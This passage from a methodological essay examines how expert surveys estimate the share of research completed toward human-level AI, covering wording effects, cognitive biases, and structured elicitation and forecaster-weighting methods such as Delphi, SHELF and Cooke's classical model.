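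The 36-year figure therefore reflects how machine-learning researchers saw their subfields in 2016, a year before Google researchers introduced the transformer. A new median wouldn't be a simple update, because the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, since 2018, and had mostly seen progress made after the 2016 survey.

Hanson and AI Impacts both collected a single percentage from each person. For dates, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three points and fitted a curve to them, but it didn't do this for the fraction. Suppose a researcher with twenty years in her field answers 5% but would find anything from 2% to 15% plausible. Her answer implies a wait of 380 years, but her range implies anywhere from 113 to 980. The spread of answers across respondents doesn't show this individual uncertainty. The 107 researchers were describing different subfields over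 different periods, so their percentages aren't estimates of the same quantity, and each researcher could have been nearly certain or guessing.

The percentages also can't go straight into the Median Group's model, because they aren't values of X. If a subfield had a share X₀ of its insights when the researcher arrived, and has since found a fraction f of the rest, then

$$X = X_0 + f(1 - X_0)$$

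An answer of 5% means X is 5% if the subfield started from nothing, 52.5% if it started half done, and 90.5% if it started 90% done. The respondents gave f but were not asked for X₀.

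## How wording and habits of judgement change the answer

AI Impacts asked the fraction question in only one form, so we can't tell from its results how much the answers depend on the wording. Its questions about dates are more useful here because researchers received different versions at random. When large, randomly chosen groups give very different answers, the most likely cause is the difference between the versions.

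### Asking for a year or for a probability

A surveyor can find points on someone's cumulative probability curve by giving a probability and asking for the year (the *fixed-probabilities* form, "by what year is it 50% likely?") or by giving a year and asking for the probability (the *fixed-years* form, "how likely is it by 2050?"). Someone who answers "2050" to the first example should answer "50%" to the second. AI Impacts (2022) asked some people how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach each of several probabilities, and others how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

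Researchers don't answer so consistently. In 2016, AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence in both forms, and also about when machines could do particular jobs better and more cheaply than people. The table compares the median answers where both forms happen to involve the same date.

| Event | Years ahead | Chance, from people asked for years | Chance, from people asked for probabilities |
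|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| A job the respondent expects to be among the last to go | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| All occupations | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 40 | 50% | 30% |

Answers to the two forms agree for truck drivers ten years ahead, but differ by 40 points for surgeons and AI researchers fifty years ahead. In every other row, people who gave probabilities were more cautious.

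Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the 2016 data that allowed for respondents' backgrounds, and estimated that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the wait for high-level machine intelligence by about 29%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 49%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, found that it shortened the wait by 57%. In 2023, the wait was 17 years with the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years with the other form.

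AI Impacts found much the same pattern when it tried its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the pattern isn't peculiar to AI researchers. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates, so Grace and colleagues average the two.

Older surveys often used only the form of question that gives earlier dates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked four groups for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The median answer for the 50% chance was 2040. For the 90% chance, 16.5% of people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the median of 2075. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median would have been the year at about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers.

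A gap of this size would change X noticeably in the invented field with 200 insights found and 4 more each year. The field would be 75% complete if the wait were 17 years and 60% complete if it were 34. A surveyor could also ask about X by fixing the fraction and asking for the probability, or the reverse. The two answers would probably not match perfectly, but the size and direction of any difference are untested.

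### All tasks and all occupations

Answers differ much more between two questions that mean nearly the same thing. The question on high-level machine intelligence covers every *task*, while the one on full automation of labour covers machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the surveyors told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

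A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet researchers in every survey have put full automation decades later. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues. The fourth comes from a December 2024 AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

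| Survey taken | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Even more strangely, people who gave years in 2016 put the median at 40 years for a 50% chance of machines doing every task, but at 50 years for the same chance of machines doing the single job of AI researcher.

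Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made automating all occupations look harder. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues add that, based on their experience testing the questions, people may misread them by including physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or by forecasting adoption.

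The surveys don't test these explanations separately, because people who received the occupations question got all the differences at once. A better experiment would give some people the tasks question after the same opening questions about jobs, and others the occupations question with the assumption about science added. According to Portfolio, the surveyors were still unsure of the cause in 2026, although they thought the different definitions and wording might contribute.

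The assumption about science probably can't explain much by itself. In 2016 the median chance within twenty years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. If fear of disruption alone explained the difference, researchers would have to think science had only about a one in a thousand chance of escaping major disruption over those twenty years.

The effect of thinking through hard cases matters more for X. If the effect is real, people who first list the unsolved problems should give a lower X than people who answer without preparation, and people who first read a history of breakthroughs might give a higher one, but neither prediction has been tested.

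The fraction question gives a third answer to roughly the same timing question. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues extrapolate from respondents' estimates of progress in their own areas and get a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. In the invented field, waits of 24 and 93 years correspond to an X of 68% and 35%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate, which is easier to quote but doesn't show which group understood the question.

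Researchers' answers can also stay about the same when the question changes in a way that should matter. Zhang and colleagues asked newly contacted researchers about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much lower bar than the 2016 survey's definition, which covered every task. Yet when they analysed both surveys in the same way, researchers gave a 50% chance of meeting the easier definition by 2060 and the harder one by 2058.

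### Anchors, narrow ranges and bins

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the limitations of expert surveys. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among people whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

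A 55-point difference between the wheel's numbers moved the estimates by 20 points, a little over a third as much. If estimates of X shifted in the same proportion, first asking "is it more or less than 80%?" instead of "is it more or less than 20%?" would raise the answers by about 22 points. A forecaster who would otherwise say 50% might say 39% after the low number and 61% after the high one. In the invented field, those answers imply waits of 78 and 32 years. This prediction is untested for X, but it isn't far-fetched, because X is an unfamiliar percentage like the one in the wheel experiment. A forecaster may well also have read a number that could sway the answer, such as GPT-5's score of 57% on a test of general intelligence.

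The middle of a percentage scale can also act as an anchor. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people sometimes say "50%" to mean that they have no idea. A survey on how much of the research needed for human-level AI is complete might therefore collect many answers of 50% that reflect no view about AI research. AI Impacts' 2016 answers show no obvious sign of this, since the calculated waits fit a typical answer of about 12%, but that question was about progress during a person's time in a subfield. Whether answers about the share of research completed drift towards 50% has not been tested.

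People who give a range usually make it too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. About 20 of the 1,000 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

Suppose a forecaster is 98% sure that X lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and is as overconfident as those people were. The chance that X lies outside her range is then about 43%. If half of that is on the low side, the chance of a wait longer than 117 years in the invented field is 21%, compared with 1% on her own curve. AI researchers may do better than people answering general-knowledge questions, since they know more about the subject. However, X is barely defined, unlike the quantities in general-knowledge questions. Nobody has tested how often such ranges for X are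 too narrow, and doing so would require counting the insights, which nobody can yet do.

The third habit concerns how a questioner divides up the possibilities. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), asked people how often various problems would be the reason a car failed to start. One group saw six named causes and a line for "all other problems". Another saw the same list with three of the causes missing. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have put 47% under "all other problems", but put only 14%.

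Insights that nobody has thought of yet belong under "all other problems". A forecaster who works from a list of known gaps, such as long-term memory, may leave too little room for unlisted ones and so give too high an X, though this too is untested.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people tend to drift towards giving every listed option an equal share. It happened with ranges of numbers as well as with named events, and less among people who knew more about the subject. For X, this would make the choice of bins important. Forecaster A gives a 10% chance that at most 20% of the insights are in hand. Suppose, as an illustration, that her answers move 40% of the way from her real beliefs towards equal shares:

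- With five equal bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), one bin in five lies below 20%. She would give that region 14%.
- With bins of 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–50% and 50–100%, three bins in five lie below 20%. She would give the region 30%, and her median X would fall from 50% to 39%.

In the invented field, an X of 20% or less means a wait of at least 200 years, so the second set of bins would roughly double her stated chance of such a long wait, even though the surveyor who chose the bins may have had no opinion about how long the wait would be. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticises the framing of a question that made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. With only three scenarios, someone who is unsure may tend to give each a probability of about a third.

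A forecaster who gives quantiles of X will probably set too narrow a range and draw too steep a curve, while one who fills in bins may drift towards equal shares and draw too flat a curve. But equal shares don't seem to explain the gap between the two forms of the date question. Asking whether something will happen by a given year offers two options, so a drift towards equal shares should raise small probabilities towards 50%. In 2016, the people who gave probabilities put only 10% on high-level machine intelligence within twenty years, while the people who gave years reached 10% at fifteen.

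### Do AI researchers have the relevant skill?

People improve at a judgement when they make it often and soon learn whether they were right. An AI researcher has only one X to judge, and may not learn the answer during their career. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and might lack general forecasting skill. They also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation.

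In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence, but the region where they had been undergraduates did. Those who had studied in Asia gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. This 44-year gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge. More than half of the respondents also guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher, although their forecasts varied enormously.

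Answers about distant dates also change over time in ways that are hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents in 2019, the group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but a shift of that size could be chance in so small a group. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average. Most of those tasks were expected within ten years, so a smaller shift makes sense. But researchers may also have reacted more to the excitement that followed ChatGPT than to any progress they could identify on the tasks.

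Interests can also affect the answers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect people who work on general AI to be too optimistic: optimists are more likely to choose that work, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. A researcher with shares in an AI company might also prefer to believe that little is left to discover, while one who depends on grants for basic research might prefer to believe that a lot is.

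The size of the effect on dates is less clear. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date was 2040 among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom were sceptical of large claims. That eight-year difference is small compared with the effect of asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks".

The results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts got answers from 21% of the researchers it contacted in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 399 people who hadn't replied. They had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for those who replied. This difference in experience hardly matters when researchers are asked for dates, but newcomers' answers to the fraction question implied much shorter waits. A sample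 with too many newcomers would therefore make human-level AI look closer than the field as a whole believes it is.

The most recent survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws its names from. This may instead make the survey's X lower. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do, and employees may share some of their employers' optimism. Employees may also know about unpublished insights, which would be a good reason to give a higher X.

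### Why the answers still carry information

Wording effects distort comparisons over time less than they distort any single date, because a surveyor can keep the wording the same. In 2023 even the fixed-years form, which tends to produce later dates, gave 34 years, shorter than the combined figure of 37 from the year before. The dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier in 2023 and again in December 2024, so respondents had come to expect both events sooner, however they interpreted the two questions.

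In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. Researchers therefore weren't simply repeating a customary number, even though Müller and Bostrom note that predictions of human-level AI tend to place it about 25 years ahead no matter when someone makes them.

Different groups of experts sometimes agree, too. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which used an almost identical question. The median dates were 2057 for their machine-learning researchers, 2061 for Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for his roboticists. The median for non-experts in Walsh's survey was 2039. The agreement among experts suggests that their answers reflect something other than popular opinion, though it doesn't show that they are right.

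Researchers also have some relevant knowledge. Grace and colleagues note that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular. Researchers who have watched similar trends in AI could use them in their forecasts. They can also get some feedback by checking their forecasts of narrower milestones within a few years. The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answers new questions every month, which should show which members forecast near-term events well. Predicting next year's test scores is a different skill from judging how many ideas are missing, but success at it is better evidence of that judgement than a job title is.

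In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Katja Grace argues that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on someone's guess about the future. She says the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess, but still describes the survey forecasts as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

AI Impacts points out that the fraction question should be less affected than the date question by researchers' optimism about their own projects and by who chose to enter the field, because it concerns past progress. But researchers still have to turn what they have seen into a percentage, and they may do that badly. Estimating X is harder still, because they also have to judge the size of what nobody has found yet. If wording and anchors can move an answer by about twenty points, a survey of X couldn't distinguish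 50% from 60%, though it might still distinguish a field whose researchers think they have barely started from one whose researchers think they are nearly done.

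## Structured methods for drawing out a forecaster's curve

Asking one question once is a poor way to learn what somebody believes about X if wording alone can move the answer by twenty points. Statisticians and risk analysts have developed slower procedures, in which the questioner collects several points on the forecaster's curve, tells her what they imply, and lets her change them. In a group, people usually answer privately before they hear anyone else's view.

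### Questioning one person

The quickest method is to ask for quantiles. Many guides recommend starting with the low and high ends, because someone who gives her best guess first tends to keep her other answers too close to it. A questioner might first ask forecaster A for a fraction that she thinks X has only a 10% chance of being below, and she says 20%. He then asks for one that she thinks X has only a 10% chance of being above, and she says 80%. He asks for the median last, and she says 50%.

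Surveyors ask for different quantiles. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% points of people's forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, usually ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% points, and warn that the curves they fit may be less reliable below the 25% point and above the 75% point. That matters a lot for X, because low values of X imply long waits. In the invented field with 200 insights found and 4 more each year, the middle half of A's forecast runs from about 23 to 110 years, and her long waits all lie outside that range. A survey of X should therefore ask for at least one point in the low tail.

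Repeated halving spares people from thinking about small probabilities. The questioner offers A a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if X is below 0.4 and one that pays if it is above. She prefers "above", so he raises the dividing line until she has no preference, which happens at 0.5, her median. He then asks her to suppose that X is below 0.5 and finds the value that splits that range into two equally likely parts. Her straight-line curve puts it at about 0.31. Two more halvings of the lower part give 0.22 and 0.125, so she sees about a 6% chance that X is below 0.125, which would mean a wait of more than 350 years. The drawback is that errors accumulate, since a misplaced median affects every later answer.

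Some people find it easier to place chips in bins. The questioner draws ten bins, from 0–10% complete to 90–100%, and gives A twenty chips, each worth 5% probability. A might put one chip in each of the two lowest and two highest bins and spread the other sixteen over the middle. D, who thinks the field is either nearly finished or barely under way, would put nine chips at or below 20%, nine above 80%, and two between, a two-peaked shape that three quantiles could easily hide.

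Chips are too coarse, though, to express a 1% chance, and the lowest bin covers every wait of 450 years or more. The questioner could split that bin, but people tend to spread chips evenly over whatever bins they see, so the questioner should repeat the exercise with different bins and ask about any differences between the results. The questioner also needs a separate box for "no insights are missing".

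### Questioning a group

Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, two statisticians, developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF. A facilitator gives the experts a dossier of evidence, and each expert privately draws a curve. The group then discusses all the curves and agrees on one that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if none of the experts believes it. If B has ruled out every value of X below 0.4, the others can ask her why, and the group can decide how much weight that observer would give her reasons. A confident or senior member may still sway the group, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

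The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping people apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. The summary has to include more than the medians. A, B, C and D all have a median of 0.5, so the medians alone would show perfect agreement among four people who disagree about nearly everything else.

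The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with open discussion. Each person gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how sure she is that the truth lies in her range. A would give 20%, 80% and 50%, and say she is 80% sure. The group sees the answers without names and discusses them, and then each person privately answers again. Analysts combine the second answers mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree.

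Roger Cooke's *classical model* differs more from the others, because analysts weight the experts by how well they do on test questions.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | Where the final curve comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on it |
| Delphi | Anonymous written summaries | Organisers summarise the last round |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Analysts combine the revised answers |
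| Classical model | None required | Analysts weight experts by test scores |

### Cooke's test questions

The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. The experts had to estimate how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert's probabilities are sound, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in those ranges over many questions.

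The calibration score measures how surprising the actual pattern would be if they were. With N questions, let p_i be the expected share in range i and s_i the actual share. The score is approximately

$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose one expert answers ten questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four ranges. Her score is 0.83. An overconfident colleague whose true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 gets 0.0018.

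An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so there is also an information score, which rewards concentrated curves. If w_i is the share of the whole scale that range i takes up, the score for one question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}$$

For a quantity between 0 and 1, C's flat curve scores zero. Calculated from the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, A's score is about 0.09 and B's is about 1.0.

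Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score, and analysts usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. In practice, calibration affects the weights much more than information does. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice her colleague's, she would get less than half a percent of the weight.

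### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one study, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. For a fairer test, they set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

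"Won" here means a higher product of calibration and information. The weighted forecasts had a lower average calibration score on the held-out questions, 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, and their advantage came from narrower ranges. That trade-off may suit someone who needs a forecast for an exact engineering decision, but for X the tails matter most, and planners may particularly want to avoid narrower ranges.

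The weights also improved single best guesses, though by less than the 65% reduction in error that Cooke and colleagues report. They calculated that the errors from a plain average of the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted combination, which is a reduction of about 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already cut the error by about 32% relative to the same average. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for whole curves, which a survey of X could do without any test questions.

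Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of these evaluations. Other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these researchers left out one question at a time, which is biased against performance weights. If an expert did badly on the omitted question, her score is higher without it, so she gets extra weight on the question she answered badly. Colson and Cooke also note large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those published earlier for the same studies.

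The idea behind the weights, that some experts are reliably better than others, has better support. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If good scores were due to luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but they didn't. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

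### What AI forecasters have tried

Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 completed responses. They asked about AI systems that could do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, and fitted a curve to each person's three dates. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of systems able to do 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of systems able to do 99% within 50 years. The survey also asked what share of paid tasks AI could do, which is similar to the fraction question. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. These answers measure capability rather than insights, and respondents gave only one number for each date.

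The survey included four test questions, two of them about self-driving cars. Four questions are too few to score a forecaster, because someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a 13% chance of getting all four right.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method to rank research questions and techniques for forecasting AI progress. Fifteen of the 32 experts they invited took part, and twelve finished the second round. The experts didn't forecast any dates, but one of their highest priorities was finding ways to validate forecasts that are still partly unresolved.

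The *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in 2022 collected forecasts that nobody could check for decades. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive reasons. They forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

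For the distant questions, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median and wins a larger prize the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and get near the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

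Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could later look up. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcome, or no accuracy incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. The researchers also had superforecasters use reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

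Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a partly machine-written summary, says that beliefs barely converged despite all the discussion in the tournament. It reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. It also reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI outcomes that later happened, while experts had given them 24.6%. If those figures are right, superforecasters' strong record in geopolitical forecasting didn't carry over to AI.

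### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and asks five or six questions about once a month. By its first report, the panel had included 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the panel awards prizes for accuracy.

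Murphy and colleagues score each quantile with a rule that rewards honest forecasts. For a 25% quantile, the rule penalizes each point of overestimation three times as much as a point of underestimation, so a forecaster scores best on average by naming the value she thinks has a 25% chance of being too high. They warn that large prizes for the top few forecasters can undermine this incentive by rewarding extreme forecasts.

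Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. A survey that collected only one number per person would have missed that second part.

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. This is hard to measure, so the institute asked whether most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote 2050 without the 80%. If one person had given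 all these answers, her overall chance would be only 40% by 2050 and would reach 50% in about 2057.

At least one of the panel's short-range forecasts already looks too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

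LEAP's first survey also shows how easily percentages can be mistaken for probabilities. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "moderate" thinks "moderate" is certain to be the most common choice, not 60% likely to be. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error and say that the institute revised both the post and the report.

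### A procedure for the fraction question

No single procedure fits X exactly, but an organiser could combine parts of several.

1. **Define the goal and the count.** The organiser writes down what would qualify as human-level AI, when the list of insights starts, how large an insight is, and what computing budget to assume. She asks about X on a fixed date, such as 1 October 2026. Then she has a few people count the insights in one well-known advance, to see whether they are using the same unit. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school lessons, despite extensive vetting, because people read it in opposite ways. X offers far more room for that.
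2. **Gather evidence.** Everyone gets the same dossier, with a history of past insights and a list of open problems. It should leave out figures that look like answers, such as an AI system's percentage score on an intelligence test.
3. **Take private judgements.** Each person gives quantiles, then places chips, and the organiser asks about any conflict between the two. She also asks how likely it is that nothing is missing. People write down their reasons and, separately, the year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI.
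4. **Show each person the dates.** The organiser converts each curve at several paces of discovery. Suppose A's direct forecast is 24 years but her curve implies 50. She could raise her median X to 68%, or decide that researchers will find about eight insights a year instead of four, or abandon the 24 years. The organiser has to keep A's original curve, because A may simply change X to fit the date she already believed.
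5. **Discuss.** The group sees all the curves without names and starts with the tails, where a stated reason is most likely to be news to somebody. It doesn't have to reach agreement. After four months of argument in the tournament, a shared curve from an afternoon's meeting would be a little suspicious.
6. **Revise.** People answer again in private. The organiser publishes both rounds and every individual curve, before anyone combines them.

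The fourth step is the one ordinary surveys lack. It is probably also the most useful, because few people will have worked out how long a wait their percentage implies.

### Judging answers that nobody can check

This procedure can make an answer more considered and consistent, but it can't show that the answer is right. Cooke's model and the accuracy prizes of forecasting tournaments both rely on someone eventually checking answers against the truth, which nobody can do for X before human-level AI exists.

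Organisers could test forecasters with near-term questions about AI. These would at least identify people whose ranges are much too narrow, and that overconfidence probably carries over to X. The best questions would concern missing ideas, such as whether researchers will publish a method by the end of 2027 that lets a model keep learning for months without forgetting. Questions about models' test scores are easier to resolve, but predicting those scores is a different skill. Murphy and colleagues plan to study how short-term accuracy relates to long-run forecasts. So far, among members of the public, they have found only weak correlations between accuracy in earlier studies and forecasts about AI, so weighting those people by their records might not change the result much.

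An organiser could also draw test questions from history, by choosing an obscure technology that engineers have since completed and asking what share of its main ideas they had found by a certain year. This is much closer to the real task, because people have to judge a total they don't know. But somebody has to produce an agreed count of the ideas for every case. The test would also include only projects that succeeded and leave out those still unfinished after a century, which makes "nearly done" look like the normal state of a research field.

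Reciprocal scoring needs no true answer, but the argument for it rests on assumptions that hold poorly for X. Karger and colleagues point out that forecasters can win by all giving the same lazy answer, and "50%" is an obvious candidate for X. They show that this problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one participant will work hard and expects hard work to lead everyone to the same answer. The second condition fails for X, because people who have spent years thinking about how many insights are missing still disagree enormously. The method also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues reply that if the other team has 50 people, each with a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, somebody almost certainly will. But for an unpublished discovery inside an AI company, the chance might be 0.1% each, which leaves a 95% chance that nobody on the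 other team has heard of it.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), make a fairly modest case for such methods, allowing that the gains may be limited to planning one to five years ahead. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill that organisers can use when a tournament's questions won't resolve for years, including how people behave while forecasting. These signs help organisers decide whom to ask, but aren't enough to judge whether a particular curve for X is any good.

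Another of LEAP's substitutes is to have the panel estimate the true value when the date arrives. For X, an organiser could ask in 2031 what fraction had been complete on 1 October 2026. By then people would know more about which ideas had mattered and which problems had turned out to be several. The answer would still be an opinion, and forecasters who knew about the plan might try to guess which opinion would be popular in 2031. But repeating the question every year would expose one kind of error even if nobody knew the true value. A coherent forecaster can't expect her own probabilities to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she should move them now. If the panel's estimate of the 2026 figure rose every year for five years, its members had probably been too slow to respond to the evidence, and anyone using their latest curve would have a reason to shift it upwards.

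## Fitting and combining several forecasters' curves

To get dates from several forecasters' answers about how much of the research is complete, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves into one. How the analyst does either step can change the forecast, even when the answers stay the same.

Forecaster A's three answers are consistent with any chance from zero to 10% that at least 95% of the insights are in hand. Fewer answers leave wider gaps. If she had given only her median and her 90% quantile, her chance that at most 20% are in hand could be anything from zero to 50%. The analyst has to fill these gaps with an assumption.

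For a quantity between 0 and 1, a common smooth alternative to straight lines is the *beta distribution*, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its density at x is proportional to

$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$$

Raising a moves probability towards 1, raising b moves it towards 0, and raising both makes the curve steeper in the middle. A's best fit has a and b both at about 2.06. This curve passes through all three of her answers, which is possible only because they are symmetrical around 0.5.

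| A's probability that X is: | Straight lines | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| at most 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| at most 30% | 23% | 21% |
| at least 95% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

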